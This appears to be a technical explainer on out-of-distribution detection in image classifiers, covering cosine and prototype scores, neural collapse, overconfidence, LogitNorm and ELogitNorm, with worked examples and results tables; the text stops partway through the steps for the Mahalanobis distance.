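# Hyperspherical embeddings and prototype-based classifiers for out-of-distribution detection: why normalised features help

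## What does it mean to detect unfamiliar inputs by direction?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model in use comes from a different source than the model's training data. Classifiers need it because they assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the problem with the example of a network trained to sort photographs into cats and dogs, which will label an airplane as a cat or a dog. A detector computes a number from the network's internal state and, if the number is too low, flags the input as unfamiliar.

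A neural network turns each image into a vector, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. Some detectors scale this vector to length one and compare its direction with a reference direction, or prototype, for each known class. Vectors of length one lie on the surface of a sphere around the origin (in many dimensions, the unit hypersphere), so researchers call them hyperspherical embeddings.

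### The task and its two measures

An input is in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and so belongs to a known class. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution. Most image research uses OOD more narrowly, for inputs that belong to none of the known classes, such as a car shown to an animal classifier. Li and colleagues separate semantic shift, where unseen classes appear, from covariate shift, where the old labels still apply but the images look different, as when cartoons replace photographs. According to *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind a widely used benchmark, a blurry dog is still a dog, and a good system should classify it.

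Almost every detector computes a detection score S(x) for the input x, accepts x as ID if S(x) is at least some threshold λ, and flags it as OOD otherwise. Researchers usually choose λ so that the detector accepts a high share of ID data, typically 95%, as in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022). This requires no OOD examples. With a 95% threshold, the detector flags about one in twenty familiar inputs however good its score is, so a better score only reduces how many unfamiliar inputs it accepts.

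FPR95 measures that slippage: it is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. The other common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, read it as a probability, namely that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. The formula in Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also gives half credit for ties:

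AUROC = P(S(ID) > S(OOD)) + ½ P(S(ID) = S(OOD))

Suppose a detector scores 20 ID inputs and 5 OOD inputs. Eighteen of the ID inputs score 0.90 or more, one scores 0.70 and one scores 0.55. The OOD inputs score 0.85, 0.75, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. A threshold of 0.70 accepts 19 of the 20 ID inputs (95%) and two of the five OOD inputs, those at 0.85 and 0.75, so FPR95 is 40%. AUROC is the share of the 100 possible pairs of one ID and one OOD input in which the ID input scores higher. The ID input scores higher in all 90 pairs that include one of the top eighteen, in three of the five that include the ID input at 0.70, and in two of the five that include the one at 0.55, so AUROC is 95%.

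So the same detector looks nearly perfect by AUROC and poor by FPR95, because FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring ID inputs. Raising just one of these scores from 0.70 to 0.80 raises the threshold and halves FPR95 to 20%, while AUROC rises only from 95% to 96%.

Papers also differ in which class they count as positive when computing FPR95. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the example, the detector must catch all five OOD inputs to reach at least 95%, and it then wrongly flags two of the 20 ID inputs, or 10%. Sun and colleagues use the definition given above, as do Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022) in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*. AUROC is the same under both definitions.

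Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, not their size. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. That is absurdly confident for noise, but the probabilities still worked fairly well as detection scores, with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits mostly received even higher ones.

### Features, logits and prototypes

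A typical image classifier has two parts. The first is an encoder with many layers, which turns the image into a vector z, called the feature. This vector has 512 numbers in the ResNet-18 network that Sun and colleagues used and 2,048 in the larger ResNet-50. The second part is a linear layer, which holds a weight vector wₖ and a number bₖ, the bias, for each class k, and computes the logit wₖ·z + bₖ. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit.

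The length of z, written ‖z‖, is the feature norm. Dividing z by it (normalisation) leaves only the direction. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after normalisation. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at a right angle and −1 when they are opposite. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use it to split the logit into lengths and an angle:

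wₖ·z + bₖ = ‖wₖ‖ ‖z‖ cos(wₖ, z) + bₖ

The feature norm multiplies every class's cosine term by the same factor. If the biases are zero, it cannot change which class has the highest logit. It only scales the gaps between the logits, and softmax is very sensitive to those gaps.

A prototype is a vector that represents a class. The simplest way to compute one, which *Prototype Fusion* (2026) applies at several layers of a network, is to average the features of the class's examples and scale the mean to length one. Nguyen and colleagues average the raw features, so longer features have more influence on the direction of the mean. If a class has two examples with features (8,0) and (1,1), their raw mean is (4.5,0.5), about 6° from the horizontal axis. Normalising each example before averaging puts the mean at 22.5°, halfway between the two directions. Ming and colleagues normalise first in CIDER,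 a method that shapes features and prototypes together during training.

The weight vectors of the final layer can also serve as prototypes. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, trained networks to classify by the cosine between the feature and each weight vector, then flagged an input when the largest cosine was low. They also point out that in networks such as ResNet, no coordinate of the feature is ever negative, because a step called ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero shortly before the network outputs the feature. Two such features can be at most 90° apart. With 512 coordinates, the features of both known and unfamiliar inputs must lie within the same 1/2⁵¹² of the hypersphere.

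### Distance, cosine and three simple scores

Some detectors measure the distance between features and others the angle. For vectors of length one the choice makes no difference to the ranking. Take two unit vectors u and v at an angle θ and expand the squared distance:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v = 2 − 2cos θ

As the cosine between two unit vectors falls from 1 to −1, the distance between them rises steadily from 0 to 2. The nearest prototype therefore always has the highest cosine, and thresholding either its distance or its cosine gives the same FPR95 and AUROC. Ming and colleagues rely on this when they treat cosine similarity and negated Euclidean distance as interchangeable. Without normalisation, the two measures can disagree. The vectors (6,1) and (0.6,0.1) point in the same direction, so they have the same cosine with (1,0), but their distances from it are 5.10 and 0.41.

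Three simple scores recur throughout the research:

- The highest softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline, is the probability that the classifier gives to its own prediction.
- The cosine to the nearest prototype is the largest cosine similarity between the feature and any class prototype; Nguyen and colleagues call their version Class Typical Matching, or CTM.
- The k-th-nearest-neighbour score, or kNN, is the distance from the normalised feature to the k-th closest normalised training feature, with a minus sign so that familiar inputs score higher.

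All three methods are post-hoc, meaning a researcher can apply them to a trained network without retraining it. They differ in what they keep from the training data. The softmax score needs only the classifier. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the cosine score needs ten prototypes and kNN needs the features of all 50,000 training images. But kNN does not require a class to form a single round cluster, because a test feature only has to lie close to k stored examples, wherever they are. Sun and colleagues set k to 50 for CIFAR-10 and to 1,000 for the much larger ImageNet. On ImageNet, they found that a random 1% of the stored features, with k reduced in proportion, worked almost as well as the full set.

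### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a network has two classes with prototypes (1,0) and (0,1). For simplicity, suppose these are also the final layer's weight vectors and the biases are zero, so the two logits are the two coordinates of the feature.

| Feature | Length | Top logit | Highest softmax probability | Top cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6,1) | 6.08 | 6 | 0.993 | 0.986 |
| (6,5) | 7.81 | 6 | 0.731 | 0.768 |
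| (0.6,0.1) | 0.61 | 0.6 | 0.622 | 0.986 |

The features (6,1) and (6,5) both have a top logit of 6, so a detector that thresholds the largest logit cannot separate them. The feature (6,1) lies about 9° from the prototype (1,0), with a cosine of 6/√37 = 0.986. The feature (6,5) lies almost 40° from the prototype, close to the midline between the classes, with a cosine of 6/√61 = 0.768. It reaches the same logit only because it is longer. A detector with a cosine threshold of 0.9 accepts (6,1) and flags (6,5), which is the desired result if typical examples of the class lie near the axis.

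Softmax also ranks (6,1) above (6,5), because the competing logit of 5 lowers the probability. Unlike the cosine, softmax ranks the short feature (0.6,0.1) last, below even (6,5), because logits of 0.6 and 0.1 are too close together to give a high probability. That feature's cosine is 0.986, exactly the same as for (6,1), because the two vectors differ only by a factor of ten.

A score built from directions alone cannot distinguish (6,1) from (0.6,0.1), because multiplying a feature by a positive number changes neither its cosine with any prototype nor its distance, after normalisation, from any training feature. If the short feature came from a blank wall and the long one from a real member of the class, normalisation removes the only difference between them. This can discard useful information, since Sun and colleagues report that ID features tend to be longer than OOD ones. Yet in their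 experiments, distances between normalised features detected OOD inputs far better than distances between raw ones.

### Neural collapse

Ordinary training can push features towards an arrangement that suits prototypes. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image classifiers long after the training error was close to zero. The features of each class shrank towards their class mean. After subtraction of the mean of all features, the C class means approached equal lengths and equal angles, as widely spaced as C such points can be. Each class's weight vector came to point along its class mean, and the network's decision reduced to picking the nearest mean. They named this tendency neural collapse. In the limit, every pair of centred class means has a cosine of −1/(C−1). This is because if C unit vectors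 add up to zero and every pair has the same cosine c, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C−1)c = 0, which gives c = −1/(C−1). Three classes end up 120° apart, ten about 96°, and a thousand barely more than 90°. The subtraction is needed when raw features have no negative coordinates, since the cosine between two such features cannot be negative. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, caution that collapse often appears on the training set and not on the test set. A new photograph of a known class may therefore land some way from its class mean, and a detector has to allow for that distance.

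### The usual test data

To test a detector, researchers train a classifier on one dataset and take the unfamiliar inputs from other datasets that share no classes with it. *Towards Open World Detection*, a 2025 survey, lists CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 among the popular in-distribution (ID) datasets. Each holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 10 classes in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100. ImageNet-1K, a larger standard dataset, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. OpenOOD sorts the unfamiliar data into near-OOD sets, which resemble the known classes, and far-OOD sets, which plainly differ from them.

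| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

For CIFAR, the near and far OOD sets are split by content. Tiny ImageNet shows objects, much as CIFAR does, while the far sets show handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), surface patterns and scenery. ImageNet has so many classes that Zhang and colleagues found no clear way to split its OOD sets by meaning, so they grouped them by how difficult they were for existing detectors. Because "near" then partly means "difficult", detectors should be expected to do worse on ImageNet's near group. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoid this circularity by measuring how far each dataset lies from the ID data in the feature space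 of CLIP, a separate model trained on images and their captions, and sorting the sets into near, mid and far. By this measure, SVHN is mid for CIFAR but far for Tiny ImageNet, so the label depends on the ID dataset as well as the OOD dataset.

Unfamiliar inputs were also harder to detect in text when they were closer to the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label parts of speech in Wall Street Journal text and used its highest softmax probability to detect words from other sources. AUROC was 80% for words from tweets and 61% for words from weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire.

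Results on older image tests can be misleading. Techapanurak and colleagues found that widely shared cropped copies of Tiny ImageNet and of LSUN, a set of scene photographs, had a black frame two pixels wide. A detector could use the frame to flag these images as unfamiliar, whatever they showed. Zhang and colleagues left resized copies of the same two datasets out of OpenOOD because of obvious artefacts, and removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images whose content overlapped with CIFAR. The CIFAR averages that Nguyen and colleagues report for CTM and competing methods include resized LSUN, so they probably make every method look better than it is.

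## Why does ordinary training make a classifier overconfident on unfamiliar inputs?

In the two-class example above, the feature (6,5) had logits of 6 and 5, and softmax gave the larger one a probability of 0.731. Multiplying both logits by ten gives 60 and 50. The predicted class is the same, but its probability is now 0.99995.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, traced much of the overconfidence of image classifiers to this effect. They write the vector of logits, f, as a length times a direction:

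f = ‖f‖ · f̂

Here f̂ has length one. Its largest entry is in the same place as the largest entry of f, so the length has no influence on which class the network predicts. It does affect the confidence. If c is the predicted class, its softmax probability is

p = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(fⱼ − f_c)), summed over the other classes j.

None of the exponents is positive, because f_c is the largest logit. Scaling f by s > 1 multiplies every exponent by s, which shrinks the terms of the sum and pushes p towards 1.

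High probabilities harm detection only when they change the order of the scores, since FPR95 and AUROC depend only on that order. Multiplying every input's logits by ten would leave a two-class softmax detector's ranking unchanged, but differences in the lengths of the logit vectors can distort it. For example, logits of (60, 50) outrank logits of (6, 1), which give a top probability of only 0.993, even though (60, 50) points almost midway between the two classes.

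Rounding also prevents a softmax detector from ranking inputs with very high confidence. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) measures confidence by the logit margin, the amount by which the correct class's logit exceeds the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits. In 32-bit arithmetic, standard software rounds the top probability to exactly 1 once this margin passes about 16.6, so all inputs beyond that point get the same score.

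### Why the logits keep growing

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for one example is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class y. With logits of (6,5) and the first class correct, the loss is 0.313. Multiplying both logits by ten, to (60,50), lowers it to 0.00005. If the second class is correct, the same change raises the loss from 1.3 to 10. Scaling up the logits therefore reduces the loss on examples the network classifies correctly and greatly increases it on those it gets wrong.

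Early in training the classifier misclassifies many examples, which limits the length, but later it misclassifies few or none. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) contains a short proof that, for a classifier with perfect training accuracy, multiplying all logits by any number above 1 lowers the cross-entropy. So no finite length minimises the loss.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyses the simplest case, a linear classifier trained on data that a linear boundary can separate perfectly. The direction of the weight vector converges to the one that gives the widest margin, but its length keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of the number of training steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million about doubles the length.

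Deep networks are harder to analyse, but small ones behave similarly. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on tasks such as addition modulo 113. After the networks reached 100% training accuracy, the updates mostly scaled up the logits, which lowered the loss without changing any prediction. They designed an optimiser that removes this scaling from each update. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, Hedges (2025) reports that training this way on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the labels, matched the accuracy of ordinary training and reduced overconfidence. This suggests that scaling up the logits was not needed for accuracy, although Hedges did not measure OOD detection.

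Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, limits the growth of the logits. Barron and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo 31, using a corrected version of cross-entropy that avoids the rounding problem. The margin kept rising without weight decay, but with it levelled off near log(1/ε), where ε is a small constant in the Adam optimiser. The default ε of 10⁻⁸ gives a limit of about 18.4, which still corresponds to a probability of 0.99999999. Wei and colleagues also used weight decay and still saw the logits grow, though this limit does not apply to their image classifiers because they used a different optimiser.

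These training losses include only familiar inputs, but training also changes the logits of unfamiliar inputs because the same weights compute them. Doubling the weights and biases of the final layer, for example, doubles the logits of every image. Wei and colleagues measured the average logit length as WRN-40-2, a 40-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. The average rose both for CIFAR-10 images and for house numbers from SVHN, which the network never trained on. In the trained network, it was 12.80 for CIFAR-10 and 10.91 for SVHN.

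### Confidence far from the training data

The architecture is a separate cause of overconfidence, one that would remain even if training stopped early. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU network assign it to some class with near certainty.

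As a factor α grows, the scaled input αx moves along a straight ray from the origin. A ReLU network is a linear function plus a constant wherever the same set of ReLUs outputs zero. There are finitely many such sets, and they divide the input space into finitely many convex regions. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and come back, so the ray changes region only finitely often and then stays in one. From there on, each logit is a straight-line function of α.

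If the two logits in that last region are 0.3α + 1 and 0.2α + 4, the first exceeds the second by 0.1α − 3. They tie at α = 30. At α = 100 the gap is 7 and the top probability is 0.999, and at α = 200 the gap is 17. In general, the top probability tends to 1 as α grows, provided no two classes have identical slopes in the region. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature does not prevent this, because the gap still grows without limit.

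Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. They still tested the construction by scaling random-noise images until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident on each one. The median scaling factor was 8.1. After they brought the pixels back into the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these images. It was less confident on ordinary unfamiliar photographs, giving SVHN images an average top probability of 80%, compared with 95% for CIFAR-10 test images.

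Ideally, the probabilities far from the training data would be uniform, at 1/C for each of C classes. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) takes this as the goal and constructs a classifier whose confidence provably falls with distance. Normalising the last features gives a weaker guarantee. In the last region of the ray, the feature is itself a straight-line function of α, so its length normally grows without limit while its direction settles. Take the feature (3α, α + 2) with the two prototypes (1,0) and (0,1) from before:

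| α | Feature | Gap between the logits | Top cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3,3) | 0 | 0.707 |
| 10 | (30,12) | 18 | 0.928 |
| 100 | (300,102) | 198 | 0.947 |

As α grows, the gap grows without limit, while the cosine levels off at 3/√10, or 0.949. Normalisation therefore prevents confidence from reaching 1 through distance alone, because with fixed final-layer weights, a feature of length one can only produce logits up to a certain size. But confidence can still be high, since a small temperature can put its upper limit very close to 1, and the final direction need not fall between the classes. A detector with a cosine threshold of 0.9 accepts this input at α = 10 and at every larger α.

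Bayesian networks, which average over many plausible settings of the weights, have a similar limitation. According to *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), a simple two-class version keeps confidence far from the training data at a constant below 1, but not necessarily at the uniform value of 1/2.

Normalising only the features also lets the logits grow during training, because cross-entropy can still lengthen the final layer's weight vectors. Techapanurak and colleagues trained with cosines, which normalises the weight vectors as well, so their length no longer affects the logits.

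### LogitNorm

Wei and colleagues instead normalised the logits. Their loss, LogitNorm, is cross-entropy with each logit divided by the length of the whole logit vector and by a constant τ:

L = −log [ e^(f_y/(τ‖f‖)) / Σᵢ e^(fᵢ/(τ‖f‖)) ]

With τ set to 0.04 for CIFAR-10, every logit vector has a length of 25 after the division. Logits of (6,5) and (60,50) both become (19.2,16.0), with a top probability of 0.961. The network therefore can't lower this loss by making the logit vector longer. It has to change the vector's direction, for example towards (6,1), which becomes (24.7,4.1) and has a top probability of almost exactly 1.

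The formula is also an ordinary softmax with temperature τ‖f‖. Standard temperature scaling divides every input's logits by the same number, but here each input has its own temperature, which increases with the length of its logit vector.

This normalisation happens only in training. At test time Wei and colleagues computed the softmax from the raw logits, so length still affects the detection score. After LogitNorm training, the average logit length was 1.48 for CIFAR-10 and 0.49 for SVHN, a threefold difference, whereas after cross-entropy training the two were within 20% of each other. With ten classes, a logit vector of length 0.49 cannot give any class a probability above about 16%, so a typical SVHN house number gets nearly uniform probabilities. Some of LogitNorm's advantage probably comes from this difference in length, which other detectors use directly as a score.

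Shortening the logits is not enough to improve detection. Wei and colleagues also tried adding a penalty on logit length to cross-entropy. The penalty shortened the logits to 1.90 for familiar images and 1.74 for unfamiliar ones, but detection got worse. The average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose from 49.52% without the penalty to 57.62% with it.

A drawback of LogitNorm is that its raw probabilities are poorly calibrated. On CIFAR-10, the LogitNorm network was correct about 95% of the time, but its average confidence was only about 28%. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 66.95%, compared with 3.20% for cross-entropy. Fitting a single temperature on held-out data corrected this, reducing the error to 0.41%, slightly better than the 0.66% for cross-entropy after the same treatment.

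For the main experiments, in 2022, they trained WRN-40-2 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) with each loss and used the highest softmax probability as the score. These are the FPR95 values, in per cent:

| OOD set | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, LogitNorm | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 64.13 | 28.64 | 84.11 | 70.67 |
| SVHN | 50.33 | 8.03 | 79.09 | 45.98 |
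| LSUN, cropped | 33.34 | 2.37 | 67.94 | 13.93 |
| LSUN, resized | 42.52 | 10.93 | 82.21 | 68.68 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 46.56 | 12.28 | 84.50 | 71.47 |
| Places365 | 60.23 | 31.64 | 81.09 | 80.20 |
| Average | 49.52 | 15.65 | 79.82 | 58.49 |

Accuracy on the known classes hardly changed. The gains on CIFAR-100 range from 54 points on cropped LSUN to less than one on Places365. Widely shared copies of the two LSUN sets contain black frames and resizing artefacts, so results on them deserve some suspicion. Without them, the average still improves, falling from 55.3% to 20.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 82.2% to 67.1% on CIFAR-100.

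The choice of baseline matters more. The energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of e^fᵢ over all classes, reached an average FPR95 of 26.82% on the CIFAR-10 network trained with ordinary cross-entropy. Switching to this score therefore achieved about two thirds of the improvement without retraining. Also, none of the six OOD sets is near-OOD.

### What later tests found

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, repeated the comparison on OpenOOD with ResNet-18. AUROC is the safer measure for comparing their results with those of Wei and colleagues, because OpenOOD defines FPR95 differently. With the softmax score, LogitNorm again did well on CIFAR-10, raising AUROC from 88.03% to 92.33% on near-OOD data and from 90.73% to 96.74% on far-OOD data. On CIFAR-100, it raised far-OOD AUROC from 77.76% to 81.53% but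 lowered near-OOD AUROC from 80.27% to 78.47%.

*GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that LogitNorm had mixed effects on other scores in separate near-OOD tests. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm raised the softmax score from 88.03% to 89.74% and the energy score from 87.58% to 91.04%, but the kNN score fell from 90.64% to 89.68%. On CIFAR-100, all three scores got worse. After 400 epochs, the energy score was 74.49% with LogitNorm and 82.03% with cross-entropy.

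Longer training widened the gap between cross-entropy and LogitNorm on CIFAR-100. Between 100 and 400 epochs, the softmax score of the cross-entropy network rose from 80.25% to 81.69%, while LogitNorm's stayed at 78.6%. Abrahao attributes this to interference with neural collapse. The results are consistent with that explanation, but they could also be due to a value of τ that does not suit 100 classes.

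Ding and colleagues found that LogitNorm training confined features mostly to a few dimensions. When they measured how much the features of the CIFAR-10 training images varied in each direction, they found almost no variation in several directions. This could well hurt kNN and other distance-based scores, because an unfamiliar image has fewer directions in which it can differ from the training data.

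They also argue that LogitNorm draws features towards the origin. They trained a network with two-dimensional features and plotted them, showing that unfamiliar images already tend to lie closer to the origin after ordinary training. In their networks, logit length was roughly proportional to feature length, so dividing by logit length is much like dividing by feature length. In their view, this makes distance from the origin the network's measure of confidence and encourages features to collapse towards the origin. This mechanism is less certain than the observation, because LogitNorm has the same value at every logit length, so the loss itself cannot pull the logits inwards. Weight decay may shrink them instead, since the loss does nothing to push them back out.

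### ELogitNorm

The fix that Ding and colleagues propose, ELogitNorm, replaces the length in the denominator with the average distance from the feature to the decision boundaries. The boundary between the predicted class c and another class i is the set of features for which their logits are equal. The average distance to these boundaries is

D(z) = 1/(C−1) · Σ |f_c − fᵢ| / ‖w_c − wᵢ‖, summed over the other classes i,

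and the loss is cross-entropy on the logits f/D(z).

With three classes whose weight vectors are the coordinate axes, and no biases, the logits are again the coordinates of the feature. The feature (6,5,1) has a length of 7.87, and (6,1,1) has a length of 6.16. But (6,5,1) is only 0.71 from its nearest boundary, and its average distance to the boundaries is 2.12. For (6,1,1), both distances are 3.54. LogitNorm's factor is therefore larger for (6,5,1), which is ambiguous, while ELogitNorm's is larger for (6,1,1), which clearly belongs to its class.

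Doubling the feature in this example doubles both the logits and the distances, so the probabilities stay the same and, as with LogitNorm, lengthening the features doesn't reduce the loss. Doubling the weight vectors doubles only the logits, so their length plays the role of τ. Training sets this length, so ELogitNorm has no temperature to tune.

Ding and colleagues support the change with measurements in which ELogitNorm spread the variation of the features more evenly over the available directions. They also count dimensions, which is weaker evidence. In ResNet-18 with ten classes, the length of the feature is zero only at the origin, whereas D(z) is zero on a 503-dimensional subspace, where all the logits are equal. Training with D(z) therefore has no single point to shrink towards. However, LogitNorm divides by the length of the logits, and ten logits can all be zero on a 502-dimensional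 subspace, so the count barely distinguishes the two losses.

On CIFAR-10 they obtained these AUROC values, in per cent:

| Training loss | Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Softmax | 88.03 | 90.73 |
| LogitNorm | Softmax | 92.33 | 96.74 |
| ELogitNorm | Softmax | 92.89 | 96.68 |
| Cross-entropy | kNN | 90.64 | 92.96 |
| ELogitNorm | kNN | 92.56 | 96.60 |

LogitNorm and ELogitNorm perform almost equally well with the softmax score, but ELogitNorm works with more scores. It improved kNN as well, and it avoided the sharp drop in performance that LogitNorm showed with ReAct, a method that clips unusually large feature values before computing the logits. ELogitNorm's classification accuracy was 94.47% after 100 epochs, slightly below the 95.06% of cross-entropy, and the difference disappeared after 200 epochs.

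On CIFAR-100, ELogitNorm raised the softmax score's far-OOD AUROC from 77.76% to 84.51%, but near-OOD AUROC fell from 80.27% to 79.68%. The near-OOD drop came from CIFAR-10, whose small photographs of animals and vehicles look much like those in CIFAR-100. AUROC fell by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and rose by 1.3 points on Tiny ImageNet, the other near-OOD set.

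## Does it help to normalise the features of a model trained without normalisation?

LogitNorm and ELogitNorm require training a new network. Many people who need a detector already have a trained classifier, often pretrained on data they cannot obtain, and can change only the score. Dividing the features by their length at test time takes almost no compute. But ordinary training lets the feature norm carry information, so this step could discard information the detector needs.

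### The cosine and the length as separate scores

The largest logit is a common detection score, known as MaxLogit. Apart from the bias, each logit is the product of the weight vector's length, the feature norm and the cosine between the feature and the weight vector. *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang and Xiang, 2023) tested two of these factors as separate scores. MaxCosine is the largest cosine between the feature and any weight vector, and MaxNorm is the feature norm. The paper left out the length of the weight vectors because it is almost the same for every class after training.

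They trained WRN-40-2 on CIFAR-100 with three different losses. Besides cross-entropy, they used focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently, and center loss, which adds a penalty for the distance between each feature and its class mean. These are the average AUROC values over six OOD sets, in per cent:

| Score | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Center loss |
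|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 76.21 | 82.06 | 74.92 |
| MaxLogit | 80.96 | 80.18 | 78.98 |
| MaxCosine | 81.78 | 81.52 | 78.96 |
| MaxNorm | 56.93 | 43.85 | 64.88 |

MaxLogit detects unfamiliar images mainly through the cosine. Feature length alone is only slightly better than guessing after cross-entropy training. With focal loss it is worse than guessing, because unfamiliar images had longer features than familiar ones more often than not. Still, removing the length from MaxLogit gained only 0.8 points with cross-entropy, 1.3 with focal loss and nothing with center loss.

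Feature length also helped somewhat when combined with cosine similarity in the right proportion. Zhang and Xiang added MaxNorm to a weighted MaxCosine, choosing the weight by how well the sum detected images of random noise. With cross-entropy training, AUROC rose to 82.34%, slightly above MaxCosine alone. FPR95 was 73.98%, slightly worse than MaxLogit's 73.09%, because of one OOD set, cropped LSUN, where it rose from 42.50% to 60.28%. On the other five sets, average FPR95 fell from 79.2% to 76.7%. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, the weighted sum reduced FPR95 from 61.16% to 54.74%.

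How informative the length is depends on how the network is trained. When Zhang and Xiang trained the same CIFAR-100 network to classify by cosines, the AUROC of MaxNorm rose from 56.93% to 76.39%.

### Class means or classifier weights

MaxCosine uses the classifier's weight vectors as prototypes. Nguyen and colleagues compared them with class means on four ordinary networks, leaving the networks themselves unchanged. AUROC, in per cent, was:

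| Network and ID data | Unmodified network | Cosine to weights | Cosine to class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-40-2, CIFAR-10 | 91.29 | 92.49 | 92.49 |
| WRN-40-2, CIFAR-100 | 77.39 | 79.77 | 86.95 |
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 94.62 | 94.40 | 96.40 |
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 80.28 | 75.01 | 89.11 |

With weight vectors as prototypes, normalising the features helped one architecture and hurt the other. Class means were at least as good as weight vectors in every case and far better on CIFAR-100, so the choice of prototype mattered more here than normalisation.

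Under complete neural collapse, each weight vector would point in the direction of its class mean minus the overall mean. The CIFAR-100 networks may have been further from complete collapse. Subtracting the overall mean could also matter, because Nguyen and colleagues used raw class means, which keep the component shared by all classes. An unfamiliar image that lacks this component has a lower cosine with every class mean, while its cosines with the weight vectors may barely change.

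Class means are less suitable for classification. Assigning each image to the class whose mean had the highest cosine similarity to the image's features reduced DenseNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 75.08% to 71.66%. A detector can avoid this loss by using the means only for the detection score and keeping the original classifier's predictions.

Nguyen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the cosine. They consider a small change to the final layer's weights that makes the network less certain about a class mean, and ask how strongly the same change would affect a test input. They measure this influence by the cosine between two gradients, which is the product of two other cosines. One compares the features, and the other compares the predicted probabilities after subtracting 1/C from each. With two classes, the second cosine is 1 whenever the class mean and the test input have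 the same predicted class, so the influence equals the cosine between the features. With more classes, the second cosine can be lower and varies between inputs. The argument supports the cosine as a measure of similarity, but experiments are needed to test whether unfamiliar inputs have low cosines.

In those experiments, cosine similarity to the class means roughly matched kNN on CIFAR. With DenseNet-101, its average FPR95 was 18.23% on CIFAR-10, against 16.61% for kNN, and 41.76% on CIFAR-100, against 42.34%. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, it did better than kNN, with an average FPR95 of 38.89% against 54.32%.

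### The Mahalanobis distance

A cosine score treats all departures from a prototype alike if they have the same angle. But the features of a class usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and a departure in a direction where the class hardly varies is more suspicious. The Mahalanobis distance, which researchers have used for OOD detection since 2018, takes this into account. The computation has four steps:

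1. Average the training features of each class c to get its mean, μ_c.
2. Subtract from every training feature the mean of its class, pool the differences from all classes, and compute their covariance matrix Σ. This is a square table with the variance of each coordinate on the diagonal and, elsewhere, a number for how each pair of coordinates varies together.
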